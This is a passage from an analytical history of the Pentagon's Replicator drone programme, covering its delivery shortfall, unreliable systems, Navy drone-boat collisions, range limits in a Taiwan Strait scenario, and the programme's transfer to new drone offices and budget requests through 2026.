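Suppose the Pentagon had ordered 3,000 drones and received 800, and 600 of those were with units trained to use them. An official could count orders and announce success, while a critic could count fielded drones and say that Replicator had reached a fifth of the number ordered. Both figures would be accurate, but the critic would be right by Hicks's own standard, because she had promised to field the systems.

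Allen and Pearson used easier standards. Allen said Replicator had taken many units' drone fleets "from zero to one", but acknowledged that ground forces probably needed about ten times what it had delivered. Pearson said DIU considered the "problem set" met and described Replicator as a "prototype effort" that it was now passing on. That description is hard to reconcile with the original plan, which was to move machines past the prototype stage and into large-scale production.

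Insiders disagreed about what went wrong. Some in the industry told The Washington Times that the buying system could not turn contracts into fielded machines in the time allowed, much as Greenwalt had warned in 2023. Others said DIU had favoured newcomers whose products were still prototypes. One former defense official blamed the Trump administration, saying it had treated Replicator as "an extremely low priority" on taking office. Another said DIU had to buy drones itself during the transition because the armed services were buying fewer. Hicks and Sherman also point to reports in March 2025 that high winds and wildfires in southern California had disrupted manufacturing at AeroVironment, which makes the Switchblade.

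The late budget probably mattered too, but it explains a shortage of orders better than it explains why thousands of drones already on contract had not arrived. Factory capacity and the readiness of the designs are more likely causes of that delay.

### Whether the systems worked

According to Responsible Statecraft's summary, the Wall Street Journal reported on 26 September 2025 that some Replicator systems were unreliable, and that others were too expensive or too slow to make for the Pentagon to buy enough of them. Some had been "unfinished or existed only as a concept" when officials chose them. The Pentagon had also struggled to find software that could command large numbers of different drones and attack with them. The Defense Post's *Pentagon’s Plan to Field AI-Powered Drones on the Battlefield Hits Snags* adds that some of the newspaper's sources blamed the military for pushing systems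 that were not ready.

Replicator's defenders have conceded much of this. Allen described the Enterprise Test Vehicle, an Air Force aircraft that was still a prototype in November 2024, as "a little bit more of a developmental effort". Aditi Kumar, DIU's former deputy director, said at the same event that the Pentagon had deliberately mixed systems whose production it could expand quickly with new ones that might fail. She put the Switchblade in the first group, recalling that AeroVironment was probably still making it in single digits when Replicator began. She said the new firms might not be able to make hundreds or thousands of systems within two years, but the capacity they built would be useful later.

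She gave the Journal much the same answer. "We wanted to fill gaps and create a more competitive marketplace," she said, according to WJBC. "Let's scale what's scalable, and then let's find other technology that might be promising." This is a reasonable way to build an industry, since a Pentagon that bought only finished products would have few new suppliers, but it was a poor way to meet a public deadline for thousands of machines. Kumar partly acknowledged this when she said that the bets took resources from the rest of the initiative.

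William Hartung of the Quincy Institute, a think tank critical of American military spending, called the delays "totally predictable". He thought the important questions were how to test new technology properly before buying it in bulk and what strategy it would serve. His point about testing applies to the finished systems too, because buying faster means finding more of the faults after delivery.

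Responsible Statecraft rather unfairly compares the Switchblade 600, at well over $100,000, with Ukrainian drones that do the same job for as little as $300. The cheapest Ukrainian drones have a much shorter range and a smaller warhead, and Allen put the usual price of the small, pilot-guided kind at about $1,000. Kumar made a more useful comparison, saying that American makers were still charging roughly $150,000 to $200,000 for types of drone that adversaries could build for tens of thousands, and that the Pentagon should aim for $10,000 to $50,000. With $500 million, the Pentagon could buy 2,500 drones at $200,000 each or 10,000 at $50,000.

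Software was the more serious problem, because Replicator's plan depended on a few people directing many machines. Kumar said coordination became abruptly harder at about 30 machines, and that the Pentagon had not yet mastered either large groups of one type or mixed groups. The contracts of November 2024 were for software to coordinate hundreds or thousands. Kumar wished she had thought about software earlier. She said that after Hicks promised "multiple thousands" of machines in August 2023, "we all went to hardware".

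Part of the difficulty was that the data engineers needed to develop the software, including test results and records of how the machines behaved in use, was scattered across the Pentagon. Allen's team spent about six months collecting it in a few shared places before much of the development could begin. Allen said the team made "tremendous progress" on software, and it may have, but Kumar's threshold of 30 gives a better idea of how much work remained.

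The most favourable public evidence about the machines themselves is Allen's account of a visit from an Army brigade commander in May 2025. A year earlier the brigade had owned no modern drones. Replicator supplied it with Switchblades and with Ghost-X and C-100 reconnaissance drones, and in exercises the commander found them to be among his most lethal weapons. His staff then spent about an hour listing what still needed fixing. The account is second-hand and comes from the man who ran the programme, but the long list of faults makes it more believable. The brigade, which had just shown its drones to Hegseth in Poland, is a land force, so its experience is little guide to how Replicator would do against ships.

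### The drone-boat accidents

In July 2025 the Navy was testing drone boats off California when one of them stalled. While officials tried to fix a software fault, another hit its side, went over the deck and landed back in the water. Reuters obtained videos of the crash and published its report on 20 August. Two rival American companies, Saronic and BlackSea Technologies, made the boats. The Maritime Executive's *New Video Shows Rare Drone-on-Drone Boat Collision off California* (2025) identified the stalled one, from its appearance, as Saronic's Corsair and the other as BlackSea's Global Autonomous Reconnaissance Craft, or GARC.

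An accident on 23 June had come closer to hurting someone. During a separate Navy test, a BlackSea vessel suddenly accelerated while a support boat was towing it, capsizing the boat and throwing its captain into the water. Rescuers pulled the captain out, apparently unhurt. The Maritime Executive quotes an explanation that someone had sent "an inadvertent command that turned the engine on".

A person with direct knowledge told Reuters that both accidents resulted from software failures and human error. One problem was communication between the boats' own systems and autonomy software from outside suppliers. Bryan Clark had warned Congress about this kind of problem in 2023.

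After the July collision, DIU indefinitely paused a contract worth nearly $20 million with L3Harris, which supplied software to control some of the boats. Reuters reported the pause, citing two people familiar with the matter, but did not report that L3Harris's software had caused either accident. L3Harris said it stood behind the product's safety, and DIU declined to comment.

Reuters mentioned Replicator only as background and did not say that these tests were part of it, but there are good reasons to suspect a connection. DIU had acquired technology for the tests, and L3Harris was one of the three companies it had chosen to write Replicator's coordination software. The day after the report appeared, Kumar told the Brookings audience that the Pentagon was now running increasingly complex tests of the software Replicator had paid for and "blowing up some boats". A week later Pearson credited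 Replicator with helping to establish that it was better for machines to "collide" with one another than for a person to "pay the price". Neither official specifically mentioned the accidents, and it is not publicly known whether the paused contract was the one L3Harris had won under Replicator.

Pearson and Kumar are right that crashes are a normal part of testing. But if these boats belonged to Replicator, it is more worrying that they were still having such basic trouble a month before the deadline. American drone boats were also expensive, at up to a few million dollars each according to Reuters, compared with about $250,000 for the mostly remote-controlled boats Ukraine has used against Russia's Black Sea Fleet. At the American price, a boat can cost more than the missiles that sink it. Steven Feinberg, Hicks's successor as deputy secretary, asked Navy officials at a July meeting whether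 some of their drone boats were worth the money, according to people briefed on the meeting.

Allen nevertheless expects historians to see the work at sea as Replicator's most important result. He said it had pushed the Navy to change how it bought uncrewed boats, and that by the late 2020s the Navy would probably have the largest such fleet in the world. Production, at least, was no longer the obstacle for one model, BlackSea's GARC. The company was making dozens a month, and The Maritime Executive reported that it had delivered more than 100. The number of those that count towards Replicator's total, if any, is not public.

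### Range

Even a drone that works perfectly is useless if it cannot reach the enemy, and the two loitering munitions the Pentagon has named differ greatly in range. Their makers list a range of about 25 miles for the Switchblade 600 and about 275 miles for the Altius-600. The distances below are approximate and measured in a straight line.

| Launch point | Distance to cover | Switchblade 600 | Altius-600 |
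|---|---|---|---|
| Taiwan's west coast | 100 miles to the Chinese side of the strait | Reaches the last quarter of the crossing | Reaches all of it |
| Northern Luzon, in the Philippines | 250 miles to southern Taiwan | Out of range | Just reaches it |
| Okinawa, in Japan | 370 miles to northern Taiwan | Out of range | Out of range |
| Guam | 1,700 miles to Taiwan | Out of range | Out of range |

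An invasion fleet moving at 15 knots would take nearly six hours to cross 100 miles of water. Switchblade crews on Taiwan's coast could attack it for about the last hour and a half, once it came within 25 miles. The drone takes roughly 20 minutes to fly that far, which leaves about 20 more to find a target. That could help defend a beach but would do little for Paparo's plan to harass the fleet all the way across.

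An Altius launched from Taiwan could attack ships throughout the crossing, and even in port. From Luzon it would arrive with only about 25 miles of range left, too little to reach the middle of the strait. The armed version's actual range is also likely to be shorter than the published figure, since a warhead adds weight and headwinds use up energy.

Ships and aircraft could carry either weapon closer, but then the cheap drone depends on an expensive, vulnerable platform. Drones stored near the strait have to stay charged, which is partly why Allen's team spent a lot of time on batteries. The battery also determines how long a drone can loiter.

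Paparo did not want to rely too heavily on short-range drones. Michael O'Hanlon, who chaired the Brookings panel, recalled him saying in 2024 that he had a theatre of 8,000 by 8,000 miles to cover and much more to do there than kill ships in the strait. The undisclosed sea drones and long-range strike weapons may well meet some of this need. In its PRIME competition, for instance, DIU had asked for boats that could travel hundreds of miles. The public cannot tell how many of the systems delivered by August 2025 were longer-range, which may matter more to INDOPACOM than whether the total was 800 or 2,000.

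In July 2024 the Department of Defense Office of Inspector General's *Evaluation of the Replicator Initiative's Selected All-Domain, Attritable Autonomous Systems* (2024) announced a study of how effectively DIU and the armed services had chosen systems to meet INDOPACOM's needs. The office's report on the results, *Evaluation of the Replicator 1.1 Initiative’s Selected All-Domain, Attritable Autonomous Systems* (2025), is dated 2 September 2025, a few days after the deadline. Going by its title, it covers only the first batch, which would include the Switchblade but not the Altius. The whole report is classified, and the inspector general has released no redacted version. In January 2026 the Congressional Research Service still described the investigation to members of Congress as "ongoing".

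## What became of Replicator after the deadline, August 2025 to December 2026

The Pentagon continued both halves of Replicator after the deadline but gave them to new organisations. On 27 August 2025, a day before Hicks's 24 months ran out, Hegseth moved Replicator 2, the effort to defend against small drones, into a new task force. Replicator 1 went to the Defense Autonomous Warfare Group (DAWG), a new body under US Special Operations Command (SOCOM).

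### Replicator 1 goes to special operations

Hicks and Sherman, who had left office in January, learned of DAWG from the Wall Street Journal in September 2025. The newspaper cited delays as one reason for the transfer. In November the Pentagon confirmed to The Washington Times (2025) that the entire portfolio had moved, but gave a different reason, to "ensure rapid procurement and fielding of various drone capabilities". Lieutenant General Francis Donovan, a Marine who had been SOCOM's vice commander, would direct the group. The Pentagon does not appear to have set a new public deadline for the "multiple thousands" of machines.

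Current and former officials told the newspaper that turf wars had slowed Replicator, and some large defence companies thought DIU favoured Silicon Valley start-ups.

SOCOM was a plausible place for Replicator because, unlike most commands, it can buy its own equipment. But it mostly buys for small, elite units, and Replicator had struggled with quantity. Two former defense officials warned that the new structure could run into problems the DIU team had already worked through. One hoped DAWG would remember that traditional contractors often can't expand production quickly, whereas firms backed by venture capital "can and will". Replicator's record only partly supports that, since some of the newcomers' products were unfinished when officials chose them.

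In December 2025 a journalist asked Admiral Paparo, Replicator 1's main customer, how the initiative was doing. "It's alive," he said, quoting *Young Frankenstein*. He added that his forces were "exercising to it live" in secure spaces and had made "even greater strides" in recent months. Paparo was in a good position to know and had less reason than Replicator's founders to defend it, but he had a reason to want Beijing to believe in it. The remarks that Hicks and Sherman quote include no figures.

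### Replicator 2 and the counter-drone task force

Lloyd Austin, then defense secretary, had chosen defense against small drones as the focus of Replicator 2 in September 2024. Hicks and Grady had consulted the armed services and regional commands much more widely than for Replicator 1 and given him several options, and he decided quickly. Iran and its allies were using small drones against American forces in the Middle East, and unidentified ones had flown over many military bases in the United States.

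In the Taiwan Strait, the Pentagon wanted China to waste expensive missiles on cheap drones. Under Replicator 2, it had to defend its own bases against cheap drones without wasting expensive missiles itself.

Austin expected Replicator 2 to bring "meaningfully improved" protection for critical sites within 24 months of Congress approving the money, according to *Small-drone defense is next in Pentagon's Replicator buying push* (Albon, 2024). The Pentagon planned to request that money for fiscal 2026. If it came through the regular budget, the deadline is October 2027 at the earliest, so it is too early to call Replicator 2 late.

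Hegseth's August 2025 memo put Replicator 2's resources into Joint Interagency Task Force 401 (JIATF 401), which was to lead the Pentagon's counter-drone work and spend the money in collaboration with DIU. The task force announced its first Replicator 2 purchase, for use against drones over the United States, on 11 January 2026, more than 15 months after Austin announced Replicator 2. It probably bought the DroneHunter F700, a Fortem Technologies interceptor that catches other drones in a net. The Congressional Research Service lists the DroneHunter among the systems reportedly selected for Replicator but does not say how many the task force bought, so the purchase shows that Replicator 2 had started buying but not on what scale.

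### What DAWG does differently

DAWG puts more of its effort into coordination software than Replicator 1 did, which began with machines and turned to the software later. Jules Hurst, the Pentagon's acting budget chief, called the group a "pathfinder" that was testing "orchestration tools for autonomy" with companies and giving them immediate feedback, according to Breaking Defense's *Pentagon officials broadly detail $55 billion drone plan under DAWG* (2026).

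Like Replicator's coordination software, these tools are meant to let a few people direct many machines. Lieutenant General Steven Whitney, who briefed reporters with Hurst, said the aim was to keep improving such capabilities in small steps rather than settle on one design and "procure it forever".

This is a less sharp break with Replicator than Defense One's opinion article *The Pentagon’s $54 billion bet on autonomous warfare* suggests. The article says Replicator failed to obtain software that could command large mixed swarms. DIU had, however, hired seven companies in November 2024 to work on the problem. There is also no public evidence that DAWG has coordinated more than roughly 30 machines, the point at which Kumar, DIU's former deputy director, said coordination became much harder. DefenseScoop's *DOD moves to make its largest-ever investment in drones and anti-drone weapons* describes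 Pentagon officials as "tight-lipped" about DAWG's progress.

Defense One's example of the new approach is LUCAS, the Low-Cost Uncrewed Combat Attack System, a one-way attack drone. The Pentagon chose Shield AI to put its Hivemind piloting software on the drone. Neither Defense One nor Hicks and Sherman say that Replicator developed or bought LUCAS, though it is sometimes taken for a Replicator product. Hicks and Sherman do illustrate their history with a photograph of LUCAS drones in the Middle East.

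### The $54.6 billion request

In April 2026 the Pentagon asked Congress for $54.6 billion for DAWG in fiscal year 2027, which began on 1 October 2026. This was more than 240 times the $225.9 million DAWG had received the year before.

That percentage greatly exaggerates the change. At the same briefing Hurst described $53.6 billion of the money as being for "autonomy, drone platforms and contested logistics", the last meaning the supply of troops under attack. He also said that the armed services would help carry out many of DAWG's programmes. The DAWG budget line therefore looks like a heading for a large part of the Pentagon's drone spending, not the budget of one small office. The Pentagon had sought $13.4 billion for autonomous systems for fiscal 2026. If the two categories are roughly comparable, the new request was about four times as large.

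The request also gives little indication of how many drones the Pentagon would get, because all the money was for research and development. Whitney explained that such money can buy equipment but typically not a large quantity of one item.

Only $1 billion of the request was in the regular annual budget. The Pentagon wanted the other $53.6 billion through reconciliation, a procedure that lets the Senate pass budget measures by a simple majority. Hurst said this would give officials more freedom over when to commit the money, which suited fast-changing technology. According to Defense One, they would have up to five years, and DAWG would need that time because it has too few contracting officers, lawyers and programme managers to spend the money in one year. But using reconciliation also made nearly all the money depend on a second bill that Congress might never pass.

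| Step | Amount for DAWG | Status |
|---|---|---|
| Fiscal 2026 budget | $225.9 million | Received |
| Pentagon request for fiscal 2027, April 2026 | $1 billion in the annual budget and $53.6 billion through reconciliation | Requested |
| House appropriators, June 2026 | $1 billion | Committee bill |
| Senate appropriators, November 2026 | An additional $3 billion | Committee draft |

The House Appropriations Committee's bill also included $1.4 billion for JIATF 401 (Insinna, 2026, *House appropriators release $1 trillion defense bill for FY27*). The Senate Appropriations Committee proposed more. Its bill summary, *Defense, 2027*, lists an additional $3 billion for DAWG and $2 billion for JIATF 401, both spread across the armed services. Even if the $3 billion comes on top of the $1 billion in the annual request, DAWG would get only about 7 per cent of what the Pentagon wanted. The committee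 was still preparing its draft, *Making appropriations for the Department of Defense* (2026), in mid-November, six weeks into the fiscal year.

The senators objected to paying for lasting needs with one-time money, not to drones themselves. In the Senate Appropriations Committee's *Explanatory Statement for the Department of Defense Appropriations Bill, 2027*, they argued that companies invest when they can see steady demand. Greenwalt had told the House much the same about Replicator in 2023. The senators also pointed out that almost a year after Congress passed the July 2025 budget law, the Pentagon had committed only half of the law's defence money.

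The prospects for reconciliation were poor from the start. Novelly (2026) reported in *‘A terrible risk’* that Senate appropriators were already playing them down in June. That month Emil Michael, the Pentagon's technology chief, said that if the bill failed, the department would consider cutting expensive conventional weapons to protect drone spending, according to Smith (2026) in *Pentagon Weighs Cutting Legacy Weapons to Fund Drones*. Hicks had never suggested such cuts and had presented cheap drones as a supplement to ships and jets. Because Democrats won the November midterm elections, Republicans have only until the new Congress meets in January 2027 to pass such a bill by themselves.

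### A drone office, then a drone command

Hegseth reorganised again on 29 June 2026, without waiting for the money. He created the Direct Reporting Portfolio Manager for Unmanned Systems (DRPM-UxS), an office that reports to Feinberg, the deputy secretary, and oversees nearly all the Pentagon's drones and counter-drone systems. He put both DAWG and JIATF 401 under it.

*Hegseth creates powerful new drone office, pulling authority from the military services* (Scanlon, 2026) reports that the office decides whether a system may advance through development. It can also stop any system from reaching the field and order the armed services to move money between programmes. The largest programmes, such as the Air Force's planned combat drones, stay with the services.

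Hicks had left buying to the services because she wanted to change their habits, but the new office can overrule them. This should settle disputes faster, but it also removes people who might have caught a bad decision. Scanlon notes that Hegseth had cut the Pentagon's independent testing office from 126 civilian jobs to 30, and that the testing office now oversees only 15 of about 110 programmes on one fast-track buying route. Cutting testing to save money looks unwise after Replicator's trouble with unreliable drones.

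On 30 September 2026 Hegseth announced an Autonomous Warfare Command with "service-like authorities", to be led by a four-star officer. Most American commands fight with people and equipment that the armed services provide. This one could presumably also train its own specialists and buy its own equipment, as Special Operations Command does. Hegseth's target for establishing it is 1 October 2027, but Congress must pass legislation first, according to Vincent (2026), in *U.S. creates new Autonomous Warfare Command*.

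Until then, an interim team called Project Agincourt is to prepare for the command. Owen West, the director of DIU, and Max Strasiser, a senior enlisted Navy SEAL, lead the team. They are to try out what Hegseth calls "warfighting acquisition", which would have operators and engineers work together in short cycles of testing and redesign, and give front-line units more say over what to buy. Each armed service will also set up its own component of the command, as Myers and Tucker (2026) reported in *Hegseth, service secretaries discuss ‘generational change’ of Autonomous Warfare Command*.

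Hegseth has some support in Congress for the new command. The Senate Armed Services Committee had already voted in June for a defence policy bill that would create a combatant command for autonomous systems (Breaking Defense, 2026), and the senators wanted a four-star general in charge (Novelly, 2026). Funding is the harder part because the command's start-up money is supposed to come from the reconciliation bill, whose passage was still in doubt in late October (Myers, 2026).

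By then DAWG had changed again. In October, Colonel Michael Penn, who commands a unit that used to work under DAWG, said the group had recently become Joint Task Force-Autonomous Warfare, which reports to the new drone office (Vincent 2026, *U.S. military debuts new Task Force Easy to enable drone tech*). The work that began as Replicator 1 had therefore been under three organizations in little more than a year. But Hegseth's June memo left DAWG's staff where they were, which should have limited the disruption.

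### Did Replicator change how the Pentagon buys?

Hicks and Sherman argue that Replicator "was never just about buying drones" but was also meant to show the Pentagon a faster way of buying that others could copy. They suggest that historians may see it as the moment when slow growth in autonomous systems became exponential, but say it is too soon to know.

Their main financial evidence is the July 2025 budget law. They estimate that it put $4 billion to $8 billion into expanding the kinds of systems Replicator 1 had bought, far more than the $500 million set aside explicitly for attritable autonomous systems. The estimate relies on their knowledge of which classified budget lines supported Replicator, so outsiders can't check it. Analysts at the Council on Foreign Relations, a think tank, found at least $7.7 billion in the law for cheap precise weapons in general. One of them was Horowitz,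 who had helped to plan Replicator. These figures for available money are plausible, but they don't show how quickly the Pentagon could buy the weapons.

Senator Wicker's statements are better evidence that Replicator influenced Congress. In April 2025 the Republican chairman called the project, which began under a Democratic administration, "an opening move toward making big bets on defense innovation" and proposed spending $5 billion a year on it. Three months later he promoted the $16 billion in the new law for getting drones, cheap munitions and other new technology to troops faster.

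The later plans for mass purchases are harder to credit to Replicator. In a memo on "drone dominance" dated 10 July 2025, Hegseth promised to strengthen American drone makers and arm combat units with cheap drones. In November, Army Secretary Daniel Driscoll said the Army would try to buy at least a million drones within two to three years. Even at $100,000 each, less than the price of a Switchblade 600, a million drones would cost $100 billion, so the Army must mean much cheaper ones, which will mostly have too little range to matter in the Taiwan Strait. A Pentagon press release of July 2026, reprinted by Seapower as *Department of War Establishes Direct Reporting Portfolio Manager for Unmanned Systems* (2026), traces Hegseth's memo to executive orders by Trump and does not mention Replicator.

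The Pentagon told The Washington Times that Replicator was not a template for Hegseth's buying reforms but "one of many case studies" of how the department used to go around its own system. Hicks and Sherman have an obvious reason to say the reforms drew on Replicator, and the Trump administration has an obvious reason to deny it.

Hegseth's decision to take so much authority away from the armed services is more informative, because he would have had less reason to do so if they had learned to buy drones quickly. It suggests that he didn't think the services had changed enough, though he has set up similar offices for other priorities, so he wasn't judging Replicator alone. He did keep Hicks's practice of having the deputy secretary personally push the work along.

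DIU kept a place in the Pentagon's plans after it lost control of Replicator. It is now the single point of contact for the new drone office, and its director is helping to design the new command. The July 2025 law also doubled DIU's flexible funding to $2 billion. The transfer is therefore weaker evidence against Replicator than it first appears.

Any increase in the Pentagon's buying speed from Replicator should have begun to show by late 2026, but Vincent found officials facing "severe technical and structural bottlenecks" as they hurried to buy cheap drones. Penn said in October that American forces were "slower, less effective" than their enemies at adapting new technology. Senate appropriators complained in November of the "lagging pace" at which the Pentagon bought innovative technology. The Pentagon may still be buying faster than it did in 2023, but it has not published the figures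 that would show this, such as how long newer drones took to get from selection to the troops.

The wars in Ukraine and the Middle East would have pushed the Pentagon towards cheap drones even if Hicks had never given her speech. Whitney cited Ukraine when he defended the 2027 budget, as did Hegseth when he announced the new command. But Hicks and Sherman can fairly say that they started early. They write that in the summer of 2023, Ukraine, Russia and Iran had only begun to expand production of the attritable systems they now make by the tens of thousands each month. Replicator probably gave some American companies orders and experience a year or two sooner, but the wars better explain the size of the spending that followed.
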